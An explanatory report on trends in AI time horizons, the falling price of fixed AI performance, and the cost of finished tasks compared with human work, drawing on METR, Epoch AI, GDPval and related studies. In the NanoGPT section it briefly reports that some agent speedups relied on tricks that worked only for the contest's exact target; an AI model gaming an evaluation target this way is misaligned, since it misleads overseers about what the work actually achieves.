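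The curve may also differ outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the trends run in parallel, a horizon ten times shorter than software's would reach a given length about 14 months later, and one a hundred times shorter would reach it almost two and a half years later.

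A horizon may mean very little for some kinds of work. METR found that the time humans needed was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of paid tasks. When the relationship is this weak, the curve of AI success against task length is nearly flat, so a small improvement in a model can produce a huge increase in its horizon.

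The people METR times are new to each project, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in two hours. METR has also repeatedly found, starting with its original study, that models do worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

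Data from AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and real work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, so the conversion could explain some of the gap.

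A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at the 131-day rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. If that continues, real work will fall further behind the trend, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct for that. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model with the week-long horizon, fell short in the tests of real work that Hong ran at Epoch AI.

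### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even for software, human time is an uncertain measure. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28–47%, because some tasks are harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggest. This hardly changes the doubling time, since it applies to old and new models alike.

The published trend would understate true growth if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers. The recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, which would make the horizons of recent models too short as well. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether it did.

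Nguyen and Fithian question whether the published horizons measure time. They estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system from the systems' successes and failures, much as Epoch AI does for its index. They also used how long humans take on the tasks to help estimate difficulty, but the ability scores are not in hours. They then stretched and shifted the ability scores to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, and the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match).

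Their model can also convert ability into hours using the actual relationship between human time and difficulty, which is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The resulting horizons predict success on unseen tasks better than METR's method does, but they match METR's published figures less closely than the ability scores do. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time, so its published horizons may be closer to general ability scores expressed in hours.

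Human completion times still give a rough idea of the work a model can do, because longer tasks are reliably harder for AI over the whole range of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their estimates for the strongest models nearly coincide with METR's. But a forecaster could get almost the same trend from ability scores alone. Human times matter for translating those scores into the work a model can do, and they are least reliable for the longest tasks, most of which nobody has completed under timed conditions.

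The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty could also change for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If a 160-hour task mostly repeats the steps of a 40-hour one, the horizon could quadruple with little improvement in ability. If it requires a kind of planning that shorter tasks don't, the horizon could stall while models keep improving at other things. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight-line relationship will continue.

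### Whether the trend is levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were just as consistent with a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

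An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, and even the low end of its interval for that model, about five hours, is above the ceiling.

The S-curve fitted the original data far better than the exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the latest models. A 50% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon is two minutes, while a 5% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is almost nine. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

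They also proposed an explanation for a slowdown. In their second model, ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Growth can look exponential for years because one technology improves quickly as the other levels off. They estimated that the curve for basic models was steepest in November 2024 and that the curve for reasoning would be steepest in June 2026. After that, exponential growth would depend on another breakthrough.

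The November update suggests that growth had not slowed by then. Ge and colleagues could attribute this to another breakthrough, and they never ruled out continued exponential growth. But their model can't predict when breakthroughs will happen, so forecasters can't use it to predict when growth will slow.

METR replies that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It sees no sign of a slowdown and therefore prefers the simpler exponential curve, which also fitted the original data much better than a straight line did. But if data from before a slowdown can't show where the ceiling is, the data behind METR's trend can't rule out one a few doublings ahead.

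### Describing tasks by more than their length

Some researchers propose that evaluators record several features of each task in addition to the time a human needs to do it. These could include what the work costs in practice, how long it takes from start to finish, what a customer would pay for it, and how much information a person has to give the AI along the way. Evaluators could then test which features predict success and look for new ones that explain the remaining failures.

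Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of two-hour tasks with clear instructions and 30% of two-hour tasks with vague ones. It would succeed 66% of the time in a test where 90% of the tasks are clear, and 50% of the time in a workplace where only half are. On the curve from the earlier example, its horizon would be almost four hours in the test and two hours in the workplace. A forecaster could correct for this difference if they knew how clear the instructions were in each setting, but not from the length of the tasks alone.

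Not every feature will help predict how hard a task is for AI. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the price clients paid was a poor guide to difficulty. A long list of features would also be harder to compare with ordinary work, because most people can say roughly how long their tasks take but few could place them on eight scales at once. A statistical model with more features is more likely to fit past results by chance and then forecast badly.

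Supporters of the idea suggest the combined cost of human and AI labour as a headline figure, partly because the people who do the timed tasks could then use AI as they normally would. A new measure would also start with little historical data. METR's January revision covered only 14 of the 33 models METR had previously measured, partly because some older models were no longer available to test.

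## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

The time horizon leaves out the cost of running a model. Estimates of how fast that cost is falling range from 7% to more than 99% a year, mostly because they hold different things constant.

A company that keeps using the same model pays almost the same price each month, because developers rarely change their posted prices. If it needs only a certain level of performance, it can switch whenever a cheaper model reaches that level, so its costs fall very quickly. If it always uses the best model, it may pay more every year.

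*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) gives Epoch AI's early estimates, which have the widest range. The newer estimates come from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Emberson, 2026), which Roodman and Bye summarise. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses sales data from the marketplace OpenRouter.

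| Study | What it holds constant | Period | Unit | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | An earlier model's test score | 2021–25 | Token | 9- to 900-fold (89–99.9%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, among the best-value models | April 2024–November 2025 | Running a whole test | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Roodman and Bye | Test score, reached in the cheapest way | 2023–26 | Test question | 13-fold (92%) |
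| Zhang and colleagues | Quality of models on a marketplace | 2024–26 | Token | 3.3-fold (70%) |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Capability, across all models on sale | January 2025–July 2026 | Token | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | January 2025–July 2026 | Token | 1.1-fold (7%) |

### The cheapest way to reach a score

In 2025, Epoch AI took a leading model's score on one of six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-4 had fallen 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's published figure of 40-fold a year comes from a trend line through all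 six record-low prices.

The evidence for the 900-fold figure is much weaker. The figure is for matching GPT-4o on the same exam, and its trend line passes through only four models released over seven months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. It later acknowledged that the estimates didn't account for reasoning models and were unusually vulnerable to contamination. The estimates also used prices per token, so a model that wrote ten times as much to reach the same answer looked no more expensive.

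Gundlach and colleagues fixed this last problem by pricing whole tests, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any seller offered. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost fell at a given score. It fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

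When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the price declines shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold on AIME. They think this is because many developers aim for things other than a cheap test score, such as speed. The declines varied even more with the level of performance. Among the models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

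Roodman and Bye cover more recent models and look for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks. They estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in maths and 7- to 10-fold a year in games. The overall rate was 13-fold a year, and coarser evidence suggests that it goes back to late 2021.

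The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as time passes. It falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors force the price down. A forecaster who applied the 13-fold average to a two-year-old level of performance would expect it to become 169 times cheaper over the following two years, rather than the 22 times cheaper implied by a rate of 4.7-fold a year.

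Both closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be cheap. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while closed models had the highest scores. But OpenAI also sells a cheap closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance.

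### Comparisons with electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye report that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These can't be ratios of annual factors, because dividing AI's factor of 13 by 18 gives a number below one, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive.

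The figures make sense if they are read as ratios of logarithmic rates, so that "four times faster" means the price halves in a quarter of the time. The table shows what the ratios imply for each technology.

| Technology | AI's speed relative to it | Time for the price to halve | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | – | 3 months | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 13 months | 47% |
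| Computing | 6 times | 19 months | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 5 years | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 times | 15 years | 5% |

The figure for computing is close to Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a calculation has halved about every eighteen months since the 1940s, which supports this reading.

The comparison still favours AI in two ways. The AI data cover at most five years, while the electricity data cover a century, and few technologies sustain their fastest price declines for that long. The AI figure also averages over many levels of performance, including new ones whose prices are still in their steepest decline, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product throughout. Electricity had the slowest price decline in the table but probably changed the economy the most, so this ranking is a poor guide to economic effects.

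### Prices across the whole market

Zhu recovered 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from archived web pages and combined them with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu then used a hedonic regression to estimate how prices changed at constant capability, running it on overlapping 13-month periods so that the premium for a more capable model could change over time.

The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Prices of matched models fell by only 7% a year. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices.

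Most of the decline came in a few steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, largely because of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and the two smallest versions of GPT-5 in September. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate measured over such a short and uneven period can't support a forecast.

An earlier version of the paper gave a faster decline of 0.73 a year. That version included August 2026, when the prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, so almost none of July's individual listings appeared in the August data. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median change was zero. Zhu therefore ended the newer index in July.

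The index also gives a model that nobody buys as much weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu estimated that prices fell 86% a year without weights and 95% a year with each model weighted by the tokens it processed. These models are too few and too popular to represent the market, but the result suggests that buyers move towards better value faster than the main index shows.

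Zhang and colleagues used actual sales and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year. They too found that the decline came from new models. Developers of closed models changed a posted price in fewer than 5% of months, and the average price of models already on sale didn't fall. An OECD index, which Zhu cites, fell by about 59% a year between March 2023 and January 2025. The three indexes cover different periods and customers, but all fell far more slowly than the price of a fixed test score.

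Following the cheapest model doesn't fully explain the difference. In Zhu's own data, the lowest price per token among models more capable than three quarters of those on sale in January 2025 fell by 57% a year, well short of 92%. Only seven models met that standard at the start, so the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the choice of test and unit matters too.

### How quickly a model loses its value

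Better models at similar prices reduce the value of older ones. Zhang and colleagues tracked leading models on OpenRouter, starting four weeks after launch. The models' share of revenue typically halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explained almost none of the loss.

A trained model doesn't wear out, so it loses value only by becoming obsolete. US statisticians depreciate software by 33–55% a year, which is far too slow for these models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that after subtracting depreciation, net investment in individual models is only a seventh to a quarter of gross investment. GDP includes gross investment, so a boom in model development can raise measured output even if most of the spending replaces models that have just become obsolete.

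However, developers carry some capability over from one model to the next, and this capability loses about 40–50% of its value a year. The share of total investment that lasts therefore depends on how developers divide their spending between individual models and more durable knowledge, and none of them discloses this split.

The 96% figure also refers to market share, and the market grows about twelvefold over a leading model's first year. The typical model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can change models by editing one line of text. Large companies that have tested their systems with a particular model probably switch more slowly.

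### What happens without six suspect benchmarks

Zhu's capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones. If developers trained some models on a benchmark's questions, those models should do better on it than their other scores predict. Zhu looked for this pattern by comparing models released in different years. Of the nine benchmarks with enough data, six behaved differently from year to year. Training on the questions could explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

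Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The models stayed in almost the same order, but prices fell much more slowly. The table gives annual price declines in logarithms, with percentages in brackets, for three ways of handling errors in the capability scores.

| Treatment of uncertain capability scores | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many possible scores for each model | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
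| Pull uncertain scores towards the average for new models | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Treat the scores as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

In the last two rows, removing the benchmarks cuts the logarithmic decline by more than half. The main 40% figure comes from the top row, which uses the method Zhu chose in advance. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct.

The last row shows the reason most clearly. A hedonic index falls faster when capability rises more or when the price premium for it is higher. Average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations over the 18 months, with or without the six benchmarks, but the premium was lower without them. A model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much when all ten benchmarks were included and 1.6 times as much without the six, so the same improvement in capability contributed much less to the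 index's fall.

Without the six suspect benchmarks, all three estimates are still about five times the matched-model figure. But two of them have intervals that include zero, so the evidence for a decline is considerably weaker. The test also can't show which benchmarks to trust, because Zhu's own analysis identified the suspect ones.

Contamination could affect the price of a fixed test score more directly. If a developer trains a small model on the test questions, it may match a larger model's score without being able to do the same work, and the price of that score will appear to fall sharply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges a related problem with distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

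### Why the price of a completed task is uncertain

The price per token can rise even as the cost of doing a task falls. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on the maths benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold, so the price per token nearly tripled. When models give longer answers, the price per token can fall without the task getting cheaper.

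Zhu tried to account for this by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. One version of the resulting index rose by 36% a year from April 2025, while another fell by 38% a year from March 2026. The uncertainty intervals for both, and for every other version Zhu tried, include a change of zero.

The main problem is that the index relies on a single measurement of token use, from the summer of 2026, while two thirds of the observations are for earlier months. If a model became more concise after its release, the index doesn't reflect the change.

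This result is not evidence for or against the 13-fold annual decline, because Zhu's data lack nearly all the models responsible for it. Roodman's report follows the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit for each score. Zhu has token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that ever offered the lowest cost. Counted by month, the overlap is 54 out of 578.

A better test would need monthly token counts for the same tasks. Even then, "completed" would only mean that the model had finished the task in testing, but an employer also pays for checking and rework.

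### Subsidies and capability that buyers don't need

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objects that investors have allowed AI companies to make large losses, so part of the fall in price may come from a subsidy rather than better technology. A subsidy affects the rate of decline only if it is growing relative to costs. If a company always charges half of what its service costs to provide, its prices fall at the same rate as its costs.

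If AI companies charged their full costs in 2023, and each year those costs then fell fivefold while prices fell 13-fold, customers would be paying only about 6% of the cost after three years. Subsidies could easily explain a sudden price cut, but they would have to become enormous to explain most of a three-year trend.

Shrinking profit margins could also make prices fall faster than costs. Gundlach and colleagues checked this using open-weight models. Many companies can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of a given AIME score fell 4.7-fold a year among open models, compared with 11.7-fold among all models. The difference was small on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 4.6-fold among open models and 5.3-fold among all models. The intervals overlap, but shrinking margins may have contributed a good deal to the price decline in maths. After also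 removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

If a subsidy that covered half of all costs suddenly ended, prices would double. That would undo about three months of progress if prices were falling 13-fold a year, but about sixteen months at Zhu's 40% annual decline. For measuring current output, statisticians should still use the subsidised price, because that is what buyers pay. Posted prices may differ from what buyers pay, since large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts.

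Buyers may also have little use for the extra capability that makes a price appear to fall. A hedonic index should allow for this, because the premium for capability shrinks when buyers stop paying for it. Using all ten benchmarks and treating their scores as exact, Zhu found that the premium for one standard deviation of capability fell from about 250% in the first 13-month period to 90% in the last. But without the six suspect benchmarks, it rose from about 30% to 60%. The data therefore don't show whether buyers value extra capability less than they used to.

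Sales give some indication of where better models matter to users. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming work on OpenRouter halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play took seven months to halve. In translation, leading models didn't lose share as they aged. Programmers evidently want the newest models, but many people who use AI for translation may already have one that is good enough. An index that values every improvement at the same rate will overstate their gain.

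### Whether high running costs persist

The best AI performance available has become more expensive, even as the price of each fixed level has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. Holding spending constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but made much less difference in maths and programming.

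The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this trend could become a lasting burden. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines the shift from using more computation in training to using more each time a model runs. In a later argument, summarised by Epoch AI, Ord says that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. This kind of training rewards a model's successes on practice tasks. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning every time the model is used.

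Ord also considers reinforcement learning an inefficient use of computation. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the relevant axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the ratio since.

Epoch AI notes that new capabilities are often expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year as smaller models catch up, reasoning gets shorter and chips improve. It gives the example of an AI system that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

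Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether a rising cost per task is a problem. Larger tasks take more computation, just as they take people more time. If a new model does a task that takes a person ten times as long, and costs ten times as much to run, it is just as competitive with human labour as before. On this view, the running cost is a problem only if it rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work.

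Ord's evidence concerns the best model at each date, and Epoch AI's concerns a fixed level of performance, so both could be right. How fast costs fall determines how long a new ability takes to become worth using. If a person would do the $50,000 job for $5,000, AI would match that price in about seventeen months if its cost fell 5-fold a year, eleven months at 13-fold, and six months at the 75-fold rate that Roodman and Bye find for newly reached scores.

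These waits are short enough that high initial costs would delay AI's economic effects rather than prevent them. But the waits will be this short only if the cost of real work falls as quickly as the cost of reaching a given test score. Epoch AI itself expects that very small models may never have strong general abilities, however well they imitate larger ones. If only a large model can build the web interface correctly, the cost of building it will fall more slowly than the price of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond.

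## The cost of a finished task compared with human work

An employer deciding whether to give a job to AI needs to know what one acceptable result costs. That cost includes failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the work:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success

Suppose a model's attempt at a task costs $2, checking it costs $15, the model succeeds half the time, and a person would charge $100 for the same task. The employer needs two attempts on average, at $17 each, so the expected cost of a finished task is $34.

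| Change | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| None | $34.00 |
| Model becomes ten times cheaper | $30.40 |
| Checking costs half as much | $19.00 |
| Success rate rises to 90% | $18.90 |

Even with a free model, the job would still cost $30, so a 90% fall in the price of AI makes it only 11% cheaper. If checking cost nothing, as it nearly does for code with a complete set of automatic tests, the job would cost $4, and the same fall in price would cut that to 40 cents.

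### What the formula assumes about retries

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success assumes that attempts are independent, so that a model is as likely to succeed after a failure as before it. METR's data suggest that it is less likely to, since repeated runs on the same task usually give the same result.

At the other extreme, the model might always succeed on half the jobs and never on the rest, so retrying would waste money. The employer would do best to try the model once on each job and pay a person to do the ones it fails, at an average cost of $67 per job ($17 plus half of $100). With a 50% success rate, the average cost could therefore be anywhere between $34 and $67, depending on how often a second attempt helps.

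The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, retries cannot raise accuracy above a certain ceiling, however many are made. Suppose a checker accepts all correct results and 10% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time, 9% of the accepted results are wrong, and this share rises to 47% if the model succeeds only 10% of the time.

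### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define a model's cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of a correct answer. They calculate it for each question, take the lowest cost among the available models and a human expert, and average these lowest costs over all the questions. They tested ten models on six benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question.

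Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. The fitted curves level off at a minimum cost, so these rates apply only to the part of the cost above that minimum.

The GPQA Diamond results show how such a minimum can arise. Erol and colleagues estimate that an expert would charge $58 a question, for about 35 minutes of work. OpenAI's o1 cost 25 cents an attempt and was right 74% of the time. With both o1 and an expert available, the average cost was $8.07 a question. Nearly all of that goes to the expert for the questions o1 never got right, which must be roughly 13% of the total. Making o1 ten times cheaper would save less than a dollar a question.

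The $8.07 estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the employer knows in advance which questions to send to the expert. It excludes the cost of checking, which Erol and colleagues left out of their main results but say users can add.

Leaving out the cost of checking answers can make a useless model look excellent. Erol and colleagues told a small model to answer GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions at random. Each correct answer cost about a fiftieth of a cent, far less than with any model that tried to solve the questions. Random guessing takes four attempts on average to get a correct answer, so if each answer cost $15 to check, a correct one would cost about $60.

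### Review and rework in GDPval

*GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, provides some of the few measurements of what it costs to check a model's work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimate that an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks in its public set, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

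They compared the cost of expert work with three ways of using a model. The first simply accepts whatever the model produces. In the second, an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected cost = model + review + (1 − success rate) × expert's cost

In the third approach, the expert keeps asking for new attempts. With no limit on retries, the expected cost is (model cost + review cost) ÷ success rate, as in the formula for cost per completed task. The table shows how many times cheaper each approach is than having an expert do the task unaided.

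| Model | Success rate | Accept without review | Try once, then redo | Keep retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

An attempt by GPT-5 costs about 76 cents, but a satisfactory result costs $307 with one try and about $222 with unlimited retries. GPT-4o is the cheapest model in the table, yet using it costs more than doing the work without AI. Unless review also became cheaper, even a model that always succeeded would cost at least about a quarter as much as an expert.

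Developers often leave the cost of review out of the ratio. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model produced GDPval work at less than 1% of experts' cost and matched or beat them in 70.9% of comparisons. If review still cost $86, the retry formula would give about $126 a task, or 35% of the expert's price. The saving would then be about 65%, compared with the more than 99% implied by OpenAI's figure.

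The definition of success matters as much as the review. Patwardhan and colleagues count an attempt as successful when graders prefer it to the expert's work, a stricter standard than many employers would apply. Other experts rated only about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic. If only that share of the losing work needed redoing, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82%, and the cost with unlimited retries would fall from $222 to about $105.

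Patwardhan and colleagues note other reasons their estimates may be too harsh. An expert would improve the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing, and employers also review work by people. But the estimates leave out the damage from serious mistakes, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic. A mistake that costs $10,000 and that reviewers miss once in 100 tasks would add $100 to the average cost of a task.

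### Running costs at the time horizon

METR's time horizons don't measure whether the work is affordable. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate what models cost per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a person. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents to $40, but costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

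Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising and that real use of AI would fall further and further behind the METR trend. But the chart covered few models, and METR had priced some of OpenAI's models at o1's rates, which were unusually expensive.

A reply to Ord used METR's data on individual runs instead. For each model, it looked at the tasks the model had completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. It estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens and divided that by the cost of a person doing the same task. Frontier models typically completed these tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and the percentage didn't rise as horizons grew.

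The two estimates differ mainly because Ord divided the spending limit needed to reach a horizon by the length of the horizon. That limit has to be high enough for the model to succeed on much longer tasks, because those successes also help determine the horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon in that range.

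The reply also reports cost-limited horizons, the longest tasks that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. The method multiplies two fitted curves, one for the chance of success and one for the chance that a successful run costs less than the limit. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a limit of 1/4 of the human cost, with a limit of 1/32, and with no limit. This is good evidence that METR's trend doesn't come from rising spending per hour of work.

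METR's result is weaker evidence that the work costs 3% of what a person would charge, because the figure covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failures noticeably raised the cost for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3, though it remained below the human cost. The figure also leaves out checking. If half of all attempts fail and each costs 3% of the human price, a completed task costs 6%. If checking each attempt also takes about 27% of the human time, as it did in GDPval, a completed task costs about 60%. The true figure for METR's tasks is probably well below 60%, because automatic tests should make checking cheaper for much software work.

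### METR's ways of comparing people and agents

Many jobs have degrees of success, and spending more on them produces a better result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model's measured performance depends on how much computation the test allows, and that an apparent plateau may only reflect a time limit. A fair comparison with people therefore requires measuring quality at a range of budgets.

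In July 2026, METR described several measures based on such curves. Suppose people improve a program's speed by 1% for every $1,000 an employer spends, while an agent makes quick progress at first and then slows down.

| Spending on the agent | Improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | $1,000 | $900 |
| $500 | 2% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 2.4% | $2,400 | $1,400 |
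| $3,000 | 3% | $3,000 | $0 |

The human-relative cost is the cost for a human to reach a fixed quality divided by the cost for the agent to reach it. In this example, a human costs ten times as much as the agent for a 1% improvement and four times as much for a 2% improvement.

The expenditure saving, the most an employer can save by using the agent, is $1,500. After spending $500 on the agent, the employer should switch to people, because another $500 would buy a further 0.5% improvement from a person but only 0.4% from the agent.

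The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person. Here it is $3,000, which is twice the saving. An agent can therefore have a large horizon and still save much less than that amount.

If agents outperform people at every budget, the human and agent curves never cross, so there is no finite expenditure horizon. The saving may keep growing as the employer spends more, so it no longer describes the agent. METR says the human-relative cost remains useful because it can rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as agents improve.

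### The NanoGPT test

METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken 142 hours and saved a combined 9.8% of the training time. It also had an AI model estimate how much work went into every record. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

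METR then had six models start from the record of March 2026, giving each up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the spending in most runs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. It reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times and found that all the progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.8, was a speedup of about 1.5%.

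The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, and many of the acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the contest, so agents working alone had contributed very little by comparison.

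The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

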